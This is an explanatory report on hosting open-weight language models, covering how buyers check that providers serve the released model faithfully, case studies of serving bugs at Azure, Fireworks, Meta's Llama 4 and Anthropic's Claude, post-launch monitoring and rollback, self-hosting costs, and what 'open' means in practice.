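Most services don't need identical answers, and repeatable answers aren't necessarily correct. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned the same meaningless token would count as deterministic. To measure quality, it is more useful to run each test several times with the recommended settings and average the results. Moonshot's AIME check for K2.6 uses 32 attempts per problem. The deterministic modes are most useful for finding faults, because an engineer can change one part of the system and know that any difference in the output came from that change.

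## Checking that a deployment matches the released model

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran the 2025 AIME maths problems 32 times on each of 11 providers of gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six providers scored 93.3%, Parasail 90.0%, Groq 86.7%, Amazon 83.3%, Microsoft Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

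The AIME has 30 questions, so 93.3% means 28 correct answers and 90.0% means 27. A gap of one question is weak evidence of a fault, but Azure, at 80.0%, was four questions behind. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running old versions of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium. OpenAI's own score for the model at medium effort is also 80.0%. Microsoft fixed the servers, and by 20 August Azure scored 93.3%. Groq had also risen to 93.3%, while Amazon had fallen by one question to 80.0%.

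CompactifAI's low score had a different cause, because the company sells compressed models. Its version typically got 11 questions right on this test, although the company promised in a press release that its models "retain original accuracy" and cost 50% to 80% less to run.

A model's answers to the same prompt vary even at temperature zero, so a provider cannot check its set-up against a list of expected outputs. Testers instead compare scores on a set of tasks, or the statistics of the text.

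### The latest comparison of providers

Artificial Analysis now runs a broader comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes three tests, which count equally:

- 500 function-calling tasks from BFCL, run three times
- 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, run ten times
- 25 questions that each come with about 100,000 tokens of documents, run 25 times

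A bad parser lowers the function-calling score, a low output limit or heavy quantisation lowers the exam score, and a short context window lowers the document score. Artificial Analysis also runs the official weights on its own machines with the developer's recommended settings, and reports each provider's score as a percentage of this reference score. For Kimi K3, the reference run uses a server with eight B300 GPUs, the published 4-bit experts and no speculative decoding.

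The results below for gpt-oss-120b come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, as it stood in late November 2026.

| Provider | Accuracy, % of reference | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104 | $0.35 |
| Nebius | 102 | $0.35 |
| Baseten | 100 | $0.24 |
| CoreWeave | 100 | $0.07 |
| Crusoe | 100 | $0.12 |
| SambaNova | 99 | $0.49 |
| DeepInfra | 98 | $0.09 |
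| Scaleway | 98 | $0.39 |
| Microsoft Azure | 97 | $0.35 |
| Parasail | 97 | $0.17 |
| Novita | 93 | $0.12 |
| Cerebras | 92 | $0.76 |
| Groq | 90 | $0.32 |
| Together AI | 81 | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | 78 | $0.21 |

Price is a poor guide to accuracy. CoreWeave was the cheapest provider and matched the reference, while Cerebras cost ten times as much and scored 92%, though it was also by far the fastest. Old rankings don't help much either. Amazon was near the bottom in August 2025 and is now at the top, and Together AI has gone from joint first to second-last. The tests have changed since then, so Together's service may not have become worse.

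A result slightly above 100% is probably due to chance, as are many gaps of a few points. Artificial Analysis publishes a 95% confidence interval for each provider, based on how much the score varies between repeated runs. Running the same 25 document questions 25 times gives a precise score on those questions, but a buyer's own documents may be quite different.

The overall percentage can also hide a serious fault. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the index in August, some gpt-oss-120b providers scored 22% on function calling, which is 59% of the reference score of 37%. If such a provider matched the reference on the other two tests, its overall result would be 86%, which would badly mislead someone building an agent.

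For another model, GLM-5.2, the main problem was output limits. The providers with the strictest limits scored half the reference or less on the exam questions. A buyer might expect precision to matter more, because Artificial Analysis lists 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the model at prices up to 6.9 times apart. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, matched the reference. The lowest-scoring providers in the August results generated roughly half as many tokens as the reference, and a customer can check token counts without marking any answers.

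### Tests from the developers

OpenAI's gpt-oss repository includes a compatibility test that helps providers check things such as their tool-calling templates. It also includes ordinary benchmarks. Willison (2025), in *TIL*, reports that running the AIME test with gpt-oss-20b on a MacBook Pro took about 3.5 hours.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is the 4,000-request benchmark that exposed vLLM's faults with Kimi K2. It compares a provider's responses with those of the official API. The trigger F1 score measures whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. If a "match" is a request on which both call a tool, then:

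precision = matches ÷ requests on which the provider's model calls a tool

recall = matches ÷ requests on which the official model calls a tool

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Schema accuracy is the share of the provider's tool calls that match the declared format, such as giving a number where the tool expects one. Neither measure shows whether the model chose the right tool or sensible arguments. Moonshot published these results for K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025.

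| Provider or engine | Trigger F1 | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,958 | 1,958 | 100.00% |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | At least 73% | 1,984 | 1,984 | 100.00% |
| Fireworks | At least 73% | 1,703 | 1,703 | 100.00% |
| InfiniAI | At least 73% | 1,827 | 1,825 | 99.89% |
| SiliconFlow | At least 73% | 2,119 | 2,097 | 98.96% |
| GMICloud | At least 73% | 1,850 | 1,775 | 95.95% |
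| AtlasCloud | At least 73% | 1,878 | 1,798 | 95.74% |
| SGLang | At least 73% | 1,874 | 1,790 | 95.52% |
| vLLM | At least 73% | 2,128 | 1,856 | 87.22% |
| Parasail | At least 73% | 2,108 | 1,837 | 87.14% |
| DeepInfra | At least 73% | 2,071 | 1,800 | 86.91% |
| Google Vertex | At least 73% | 1,945 | 1,668 | 85.76% |
| Together | At least 73% | 1,893 | 1,602 | 84.63% |
| NovitaAI | 72.22% | 1,778 | 1,715 | 96.46% |
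| Chutes | 68.10% | 3,657 | 3,037 | 83.05% |

The pass mark of 73% is just below the 76% that Moonshot's own API averaged when Moonshot ran the test on it repeatedly. Even that API averaged only 76% because, at a temperature of 1.0, the model may call a tool on one run and not on another, given the same prompt.

The official model called a tool on nearly half of the requests, so a model that called one every time would still have an F1 of about 66%, and only scores above that are useful. Chutes came close to calling one every time, since its score implies that it matched nearly all of the official calls and made about 1,750 extra ones. NovitaAI missed the pass mark by less than a point, which could easily be chance.

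Parasail and DeepInfra had almost the same schema accuracy as vLLM, which many providers use. A provider may therefore lose about 13% of its tool calls just by running vLLM without the extra steps in Moonshot's API, such as constrained decoding.

A provider's results for one model don't carry over to another. On the same day, DeepInfra had a schema accuracy of 100% with the older K2-0905. Groq also had 100% with K2-0905, but its trigger F1 was 69.5%, below the model's pass mark of 80%.

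With the release of K2.6, Moonshot expanded the project into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which has six checks:

1. Whether the API enforces the required sampling settings, which a provider must pass before going on
2. OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images
3. MMMU Pro, a set of questions about varied images
4. AIME 2025, whose long answers can expose cache bugs and damage from quantisation
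5. The tool-call test
6. SWE-bench, for agentic coding

Moonshot reports that the full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 GPUs each. Outsiders can't run all of it, because Moonshot hasn't released the SWE-bench part.

Moonshot AI competes with the companies it tests. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the results alongside a claim that Moonshot's own API greatly improves tool calling. But Moonshot has published the test code and half of the 4,000 requests, so providers can check much of the result themselves.

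### Comparing the text itself

If a provider swapped in a similar model that solves the same problems, a capability test might miss the change. Statistical audits check for differences in how often the deployed and released models produce each possible text.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed model equality testing, which compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the provider and one from a trusted copy of the model. The test measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, these similarities should differ only by chance.

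This test needs only text, but small formatting differences can distort its results. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried a version that compares answers character by character. This version flagged Hugging Face's hosted Mistral-7B in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character. After they restored the space, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

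Their own method, the rank-based uniformity test, takes one answer from the provider and 100 from a local copy for each of 100 prompts. The local copy ranks every possible next token by probability, and each answer gets a score based on how far down those rankings its tokens were. The tester then finds the position of the provider's answer among the 100 local ones, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to land anywhere, so about ten of the 100 positions should fall in each tenth of the range. With n prompts and the positions r sorted from lowest to highest, the test measures unevenness as:

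ω² = 1 ÷ 12n + Σᵢ ((2i − 1) ÷ 2n − rᵢ)²

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that secretly sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a quantised model. On average across those shares, the test detected 4-bit versions 39% of the time for Gemma-2-9B, 59% for Mistral-7B and 64% for Llama-3.2-3B. It detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. When applied to real providers, it flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, but it couldn't show what they had changed.

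Token-DiFR, the method from Karvonen and colleagues, detects smaller changes because it also uses the provider's random seed. The tester feeds the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model, adds the same random noise to the scores and checks which token has the highest total at each position. Suppose token A has the highest total, 4.2, but the provider returned B, with 4.1. Rounding could easily explain that gap of 0.1, but probably not the gap of 2.7 if the provider had returned C, with 1.5. Averaged over 300 tokens, these gaps separated 4-bit from honest output almost perfectly.

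Small changes are harder to detect when the tester and the provider use different GPUs. For example, a temperature of 1.1 was hard to distinguish from 1.0 with Qwen3-30B. The test also requires the provider to use a known sampling method and accept a seed. A tester can avoid both requirements by setting the temperature to zero, but Moonshot's API for K3 doesn't allow that.

Ventor-QTest needs no local copy, provided that the developer's API reveals token probabilities. Wu and colleagues gave each provider 12 prompts that ask for a random choice between digits, and sent each prompt 50 times. They then compared how often each digit came back with its probability in the official API. If the official probability of digit i is πᵢ and the provider's is θᵢ, the difference is:

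D = Σᵢ θᵢ ln(θᵢ ÷ πᵢ)

For example, if the official model outputs each of two digits half the time and the provider's model outputs them 80% and 20% of the time, D is 0.19. Wu and colleagues average D over the prompts and subtract the amount expected from chance alone. The 600 requests cost about a third of a cent.

They also had each provider write 20 texts of 500 tokens and measured each token's surprise, meaning how unlikely it was under the official model. For a faithful copy, the average surprise should be close to what the official model's own probabilities predict. The gap between the two, or drift, may reveal a provider that is usually accurate but occasionally far off.

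| Method | Needed from the provider | Needed for the reference | Requests to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | Text from a trusted copy | 200–250 per test, with ten tests for a verdict |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text | A local copy with token probabilities | 100 |
| Token-DiFR | Text and a known seed, or temperature zero | A local copy with token scores | A few hundred tokens for 4-bit weights, more for subtler changes |
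| Ventor-QTest, digit choices | Text | An API with token probabilities | 600 of one token each |
| Ventor-QTest, long texts | Text | An API that can score existing text | 20 of 500 tokens each |

### Different is not always worse

Wu and colleagues applied both parts of Ventor-QTest to DeepSeek V4 Flash through the official API and six other providers. They then ran Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks in which an agent uses the command line.

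| Provider | Difference in digit choices | Largest drift in 20 texts | Terminal-Bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | -0.001 | 0.035 | 48 (53.9%) |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.029 | 45 (50.6%) |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.159 | 0.029 | 53 (59.6%) |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.020 | 38 (42.7%) |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.050 | 52 (58.4%) |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.035 | 46 (51.7%) |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.060 | 33 (37.1%) |

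All six providers' digit choices differed from those of DeepSeek's official API by far more than chance would explain. Ark and StreamLake still passed more tasks than the official API, and Aliyun, whose digit choices differed most, passed only three fewer. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all seven services scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, a range of only ten questions out of 198. These scores had no clear link to digit choices or to tasks passed, but with such a narrow range and only seven services, the study could have missed a moderate link.

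DigitalOcean had the largest drift and the lowest Terminal-Bench score. On the quarter of tasks that needed the fewest model requests, it passed 82.6%, higher than the 76.5% average for five of the other services. On the quarter that needed the most, it passed 13.6%, compared with 28.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a rare, large deviation has more chances to do harm during a long task.

Slow responses explain DigitalOcean's deficit at least as well as drift does, because 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts. The deficit was largest in the second-shortest quarter of tasks, at 31 points, and was only 15 points in the longest quarter. StreamLake had nearly as much drift as DigitalOcean but passed more tasks than the official API. Wu and colleagues also collected the DigitalOcean results separately and ran the audits and the benchmark at different times. A buyer who needs a service for long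 tasks should therefore test it on long tasks instead of relying on a drift score.

The choice of reference matters too, because a developer's API may include steps missing from the weights, and developers also make mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic took weeks to find it. Artificial Analysis runs the weights itself to avoid depending on the developer's service. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the official API scored slightly above that reference.

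### Mistakes, substitution and recognised tests

A statistical difference doesn't show what caused it. An honest provider may be running different software, one faulty server in a large pool may be answering some of the requests, or a provider may have switched to a cheaper model without telling anyone.

Evidence from outside the test is more useful for telling a mistake from deception. Microsoft explained Azure's fault, and the score recovered after the fix, so that was clearly a mistake. DeepInfra labelled its version of V4 Flash as FP8, so its customers knew the precision. The other providers in that study did not state their precision, so their customers had to guess it, but this doesn't prove deception.

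A dishonest provider could also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. If the questions are public, the provider can send requests that match them to the correct model and everything else to a cheaper one. Keeping the questions secret helps for a while, but the provider sees each question when it arrives and can learn what the tests look like. Twelve prompts asking for random digits, each sent 50 times, would be easy to spot. Wu and colleagues describe this as a possible attack and don't accuse any provider of it.

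Zhu and colleagues reduce the risk by sending each prompt once and using prompts from real conversations. They haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. A buyer can do something similar by mixing test requests into normal traffic from the same account.

Hardware attestation could offer stronger evidence. The server's processor contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the server starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with that key. The customer's program checks the signature and the fingerprint, then sends its request over an encrypted connection that only the checked software can read. If that software also verifies the weight files, the provider can't use a different model for ordinary traffic without changing the fingerprint.

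Attestation works only if the customer knows which fingerprint to expect, so the provider must disclose its software or let someone trustworthy inspect it. It also proves only which software is running, not that the software works properly. Azure's old version of vLLM could have passed attestation and still ignored the effort setting.

In principle, a provider could instead supply a mathematical proof that it computed an answer correctly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token to produce such a proof for Llama-2-7B. At that rate, proving a 100-token answer would take about three days.

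### A test plan for a small budget

Repeating the work of Artificial Analysis would be expensive, since its three tests involve 4,625 attempts per provider, and the document questions alone use over 60 million input tokens. A buyer with one application can learn most of what matters from a much smaller test:

1. Look up published results for the exact model, and read the separate scores for tool calls, reasoning and long documents. Ask the provider for its precision, engine version, output limit and context limit.
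2. Send 20 hard questions at the lowest and highest reasoning effort, and compare the number of tokens. If they are about the same, the setting probably isn't working. Send the same questions to the developer's API too. A provider that writes half as much is probably cutting answers short or reducing the effort.
3. If the application uses tools, send a few hundred requests with real tool definitions, including some that need no tool. Count the invalid calls, the missing calls and the unnecessary ones. For Kimi K2 models, Moonshot's public requests can serve as the test.
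4. Choose about 200 tasks from the application, including the longest, and keep them private. Run them on the developer's API twice to see how much the results vary by chance, then on the provider at about the same time. Record timeouts separately from wrong answers.
5. If the developer's API gives token probabilities, add the digit test from Ventor-QTest. It is cheap enough to repeat often, and a sudden change is a good reason to run the private tasks again.

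At the prices in the gpt-oss-120b table, one run of 200 tasks would cost between $15 and $152. If the two services get different results on one task in ten, a drop in score of less than about 4 points could be due to chance.

A provider that does badly should get the exact requests and raw responses, since it may be able to fix the fault within days, as Azure did. If it can't, switching to another provider is often easier than investigating further. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 11 providers even for a model as large as K3.

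## Running the service after launch: failures, updates and cost

A test before launch covers one version of a service, usually under light load. After launch, traffic changes from hour to hour, engineers update the engine and the prompts, and the model's developer may correct the published files. The operator has to notice when answers get worse, return to a version that worked, and keep the machines busy enough to justify their cost.

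### How hosts of the same model differ

Li and colleagues provide the broadest measurements of running services, based on AI Ping's records from October to December 2025. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own price. Speed and context length varied much more, and the developer's API was not always the fastest.

Some hosts handled more than a million calls and were slow on fewer than 0.3% of them, while others with less traffic were slow on nearly 5%. Li and colleagues don't publish the delay that counts as "slow", so an operator can use these rates to rank hosts but not to compare them with its own service. The ranking also goes out of date, because several models responded faster at the end of the period than in their first week.

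A program that uses a less common API format can be hard to move to another host. Of 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 supported each tested model through OpenAI's format, but only 3.6 through Anthropic's.

Hosts also reported errors inconsistently. A web server attaches a status code to each reply. A 200 means success, a 429 means too many requests, and codes from 500 up mean a fault on the server. Client programs often retry after a 429 or a 500 but not after a 200. Some hosts returned 200 with an empty body or with an error message in place of the answer. Others reported their own faults as 400, the code for a client error. Li and colleagues rate the false 200s as very frequent but give no counts.

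Customers also kept using old versions. DeepSeek-V3/R1 still had more traffic than V3.1 or V3.2, and Qwen2.5-72B remained in use after Qwen3 came out. A likely reason is that customers had already tested their prompts on the old model, though a single quarter of data can't confirm this. A host therefore has to keep several versions running, and retiring one forces the customers who use it to test their prompts again.

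The sample covers one service's users, and about 89% of the requests came from China. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which routes requests between hosts and so benefits if customers believe hosts differ. The researchers calculate that routing cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average output speed by about 90%, compared with the developers' own APIs. But they did not check whether the cheaper or faster hosts gave equally good answers.

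### Kimi K2.5 on launch day

Fireworks AI, a model host, has described returning false 200s when it launched Kimi K2.5 and received more requests than it could handle. Its gateway, the server that receives requests, should have rejected the excess with a 429, but a wrong setting made it return a 200 with an empty body. Customers' programs crashed when they tried to read the reply and didn't retry. Fireworks then fixed the gateway to return 429s.

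A second fault made the model look unreliable. While planning a tool call, K2.5 occasionally produced the end-of-answer token in the middle of its reasoning, so the customer received a fragment of reasoning and no call. Fireworks says this happened in roughly one request in a hundred. Fireworks consulted Moonshot and used constrained decoding to block the token until the reasoning was over. Moonshot's own API has a similar block, another part of the service that doesn't come with the weights.

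Fireworks is describing its own product, in a post that also advertises the product's speed and price. It doesn't state how many requests failed or for how long. Its admissions of outages are fairly credible, since a host has little reason to invent them. Its claim that the remaining instability comes from the model is less credible, because it shifts blame away from the host and Fireworks reports no test that separates problems in the model from problems in its own service.

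### The first days of Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on 5 April 2025. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, asked Scout to summarise a long online discussion. Scout wrote nonsense when run through OpenRouter, then repeated two words until it reached the limit of 20,000 tokens. It followed the instructions when run through Groq, but Groq capped the output at 2,048 tokens. Meta advertised a context of 10 million tokens for Scout, while hosts offered 128,000 or 328,000. Meta's own notebook listed a limit of 1.4 million tokens on eight H100s, so bugs don't explain all of that gap.

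Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, blamed the uneven quality on hosts that were still stabilising their software. He expected that work to take several days and denied that Meta had trained on test questions.

There was good evidence for software faults, and Unsloth lists several that it or others fixed. Meta changed a setting for long texts in its published files after release, and engines had to make the same change. Some engines used the wrong value for a small constant in the attention layers. vLLM applied one normalisation step across all attention heads together instead of to each head separately. Fixing this vLLM error raised a score on MMLU Pro, a broad knowledge test, from 68.58% to 71.53%.

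One customer, the accounting-software company Digits, saw a similar gain with Scout after updating vLLM. Its *Significant Performance Improvements in Llama-4-Scout with Latest vLLM Updates* reports that accuracy on the company's own benchmark rose from 46.4% to 51.9% and the average wait fell from 4.89 seconds to 1.98. The rate of invented content rose slightly, from 0.46% to 0.58%.

Other complaints were unrelated to hosts. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reports that Meta had promoted Maverick with a score from LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, but the score came from a different version tuned for conversation. That version was not available to download, so fixing the engine could not reproduce its score. Maverick also scored only 16% in one user's run of a coding benchmark, and an unverified anonymous post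 alleged that managers had suggested training on test sets.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun had almost no part in the language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this first-hand. vLLM ran the released Maverick and got 80.4% on MMLU Pro, against Meta's 80.5%, so that published score, at least, came from the weights people could download. Al-Dahle was right that hosts had bugs, but this didn't address the complaint about LMArena.

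### Three bugs in Claude

Closed models need the same work. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming million-token version. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The router also tended to send users back to the same server, so some got bad answers repeatedly while others were unaffected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

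The second bug, a wrong setting on Google's TPU chips, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. This produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters that Karvonen and colleagues mention. They describe this bug together with the third, but the two had separate causes.

The third bug came from a shortcut in sampling. Finding the highest-scoring tokens exactly is slow when the scores are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used an approximate search. A compiler fault sometimes made the search drop the best token, depending on the batch size. A workaround that Anthropic added for another problem in December 2024 had accidentally hidden this fault. Engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact search and accepted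 a small loss of efficiency.

The routing bug lasted a month. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no system for matching them to recent changes, and nobody immediately suspected the load balancer.

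Anthropic announced the fix too early. On 9 September it declared two issues resolved, but three days later it found that one of them had also affected Claude Opus 3 (*Model output quality*, 2025).

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a more specific criticism from the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single pieces of code. Checking that the sampler never drops the top token takes much less computing than running a benchmark, although this bug appeared so inconsistently that such a check might have missed it.

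Anthropic controlled the weights, the sampling code and the router, so it could trace a complaint through every layer and undo a change for all its direct customers. The Llama 4 fixes were spread over Meta's files, vLLM and llama.cpp, and each host then had to install them. But outsiders could find those faults because the code was public, and a customer with a bad host could try another. Claude's customers had to wait for Anthropic to find the cause. Some could have moved to Amazon's or Google's cloud, where the routing bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, but they couldn't have known that at the time.

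### What to monitor

These failures suggest a short list of signals. Ordinary server monitoring, which watches for crashes and error codes, would miss most of them.

| Signal | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Replies marked 200 that are empty or unreadable | Overload that looks like success |
| Time to first token and output speed for the slowest requests, per model | Too little capacity at busy hours |
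| Replies that end during the reasoning, or at the length limit | A missing decoding rule or a low output cap |
| Missing and invalid tool calls | Template or parser faults |
| Characters from a script that nobody asked for | Corrupted sampling |
| Share of input tokens served from the cache | Lost conversation history, or a changed prompt prefix |
| A fixed set of questions sent through the public address, with results split by server | Misrouting, or one faulty machine |
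| User complaints, on the same timeline as every change | Faults that the tests don't cover |

The cache hit rate is worth monitoring after an update, because a fall may reveal a bug before anyone complains about the answers. In spring 2026, a bug made Claude Code repeatedly delete its earlier reasoning, and each deletion also made the cached prompt unusable. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

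### Updating and rolling back

To return to a working version, the operator needs the engine image and launch command as well as the saved prompts and settings. The operator should also pin the exact revision of the developer's files. Otherwise, a server that downloads the latest files each time it restarts can pick up a change like Meta's to the Llama 4 settings and behave differently without anyone having decided that it should.

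A new version should first receive a small share of the traffic while the old one keeps running. The trial has to be long enough to catch rare faults. If a fault spoils one request in a hundred, the chance that it hasn't appeared is 37% after 100 requests and less than 1% after 500. The trial should also include long conversations, because K2.5's tool problems and Claude Code's lost reasoning would hardly show up in single questions.

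The operator should decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback, and then roll back before looking for the cause. Anthropic, for example, withdrew the suspect sampling code for Sonnet 4 without being able to reproduce the fault. The operator should also check every other model that uses the same code, as the late discovery about Opus 3 shows.

Users can also dislike a change that passed its tests. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium after tests showed slightly weaker results and much shorter waits. Users found Claude Code less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after five weeks. It now plans a trial period for similar changes.

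### Cost per token

The cost of a self-hosted model depends on the tokens it actually serves:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

Suppose a server with eight GPUs costs $40 an hour and can generate 2,000 tokens a second. At full load it produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, which cost $5.56 per million. At 20% of that load it produces 1.44 million, and the cost rises to $27.78 per million because the server still costs $40 an hour.

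Rental prices for the same chips also differ a lot. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for actual deals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 since 1 October, up 17%, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The large clouds charge more. Laurent's *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026) lists complete eight-GPU servers at Amazon and Google. The table applies the same speed, 2,000 tokens a second, to each.

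| Eight H100s | Per hour | Per million tokens, full | Per million tokens, 20% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deals | $21.92 | $3.04 | $15.22 |
| Median advertised price | $28.24 | $3.92 | $19.61 |
| Nebius | $36.00 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Amazon | $55.04 | $7.64 | $38.22 |
| Google | $88.49 | $12.29 | $61.45 |

Few services run at full capacity all day. AI Ping's traffic was lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning and highest between 3 and 4 in the afternoon, so a server large enough for the afternoon is partly idle at night. Keeping a second server in case the first fails halves the average use per server.

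Newer chips cost more to rent, and their prices have been rising. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) found that the median advertised price for the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of chips on offer also changed. Anyone comparing the cost of hosting a model with the cost of using an API should use this month's prices for both.

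Staff are the other large cost. Suppose an operator spends $20,000 a month on engineering time for one service, or about $27 an hour around the clock. The $40 server then costs $67 an hour, or $9.36 per million tokens when full and about $47 at 20% use. If the same staff run ten such servers, their time adds less than $3 an hour to each, which favours large operators. Staff time is probably the cost that first-time hosts underestimate most.

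### When renting is cheaper

The effect of staff on total cost is clearest with small models. In Li and colleagues' routing example, about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, with 660 million output tokens, cost 4,577 yuan. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $650, less than the engineer in the last example costs per working day. Even if the whole amount is attributed to output tokens, they cost about $1 per million.

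At 8 bits, the model fits on a single H100. At $2.74 an hour, that GPU would have to average about 770 output tokens a second, day and night, to match the hosted price. With answers as long as those in the sample, this means about 150,000 requests a day. If the operator must also pay for the engineer, the target rises to more than 8,000 tokens a second, which is unrealistic for one H100. A company with little traffic and no suitable staff should therefore use a hosted service.

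For a very large model, the result depends on the kind of request. The host Novita lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. Its input and output prices are about three-eighths of those for Claude Fable 5.2, which Willison gives as $8 and $40. At EconoTimes' late-November price of $10.85 per GPU-hour, the eight B300s that K3 needs cost $86.80 an hour. Umans measured 552 output tokens a second on such a server handling 16 requests at a time. That works out to about $44 per million output tokens, nearly three times Novita's price. A customer with more simultaneous requests would pay less per token.

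For coding agents, output tokens make up only a small part of the bill. A request of the median size in vLLM's study, with 142,000 input tokens, 96% of them cached, and 444 output tokens, would cost about 6.5 cents at Novita's prices, with output accounting for a tenth of that. At this rate, the B300 server would cover its costs, excluding staff, with about 1,340 requests an hour, or one every 2.7 seconds. It would have to generate about 166 tokens a second, process about 2,100 uncached input tokens a second, and keep many long conversations in its cache. An operator would need to run a trial with real sessions to find out whether the server can do this at an acceptable speed.

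In the same example, the request would cost 43 cents if none of the input came from the host's cache. So anyone who runs agents on a hosted model should check how many cached tokens are on the bill before deciding that hosting is cheaper.

Self-hosting makes most sense when traffic is steady and heavy and the company already has engineers on call. It can also be worth a higher price if the data must stay in-house, or if an application depends on an old version that hosts may withdraw. Otherwise, it is usually better to start with a hosted model and record the real traffic for a few weeks: requests per hour, prompt and answer lengths, and the share of cached input. The operator can then replay that traffic for a day on a rented server with eight B300s, which costs about $2,100, and compare the two bills.

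## Who can use an open-weight model in practice

If renting is cheaper for most customers, most people who use a model like Kimi K3 will never handle its weights. They will send requests to a company that hosts it, much as they would with a closed model. Whether K3 is still open for them depends on what "open" means. It can mean that people are allowed to download a model, that they can run it, that they can run it as well as its developer does, or that they can study and change it.

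The table shows how these four meanings apply to K3 and to a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. The Innermost Loop (2026), a newsletter, describes the Qwen model as a 17 GB file under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software it covers.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Download it | Anyone | Anyone with 1.56 TB of storage |
| Run it | Anyone with a good laptop | Anyone who can buy or rent eight B300s |
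| Run it as well as the developer | A careful user with more memory than the 17 GB file needs | Hosts with specialist engineers, and not in every respect |
| Study or change it | Anyone who can rent a GPU or two | Companies and well-funded laboratories |

The small model's 17 GB file holds about 5 bits for each of its 27 billion parameters, so it is almost certainly a quantised version. At 16 bits, the weights would take 54 GB. Someone who downloads this file may not get results that match the model's published scores.

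Changing a model takes more memory than running it. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program keeps the weights, a full-precision copy of them, a correction for each weight and two running averages. That is 432 GB for the Qwen model, which fits on two B300s, and about 45 TB for K3, which needs more than 150. A method called LoRA needs much less memory because it freezes the weights and trains a small set of extra numbers, but you still have to load all of K3.

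### What the definitions of openness require

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition (2024) requires developers to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data. People must also be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. K3 doesn't meet the definition because Moonshot AI hasn't described the training data and large hosting companies need permission to use the model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the definition requires.

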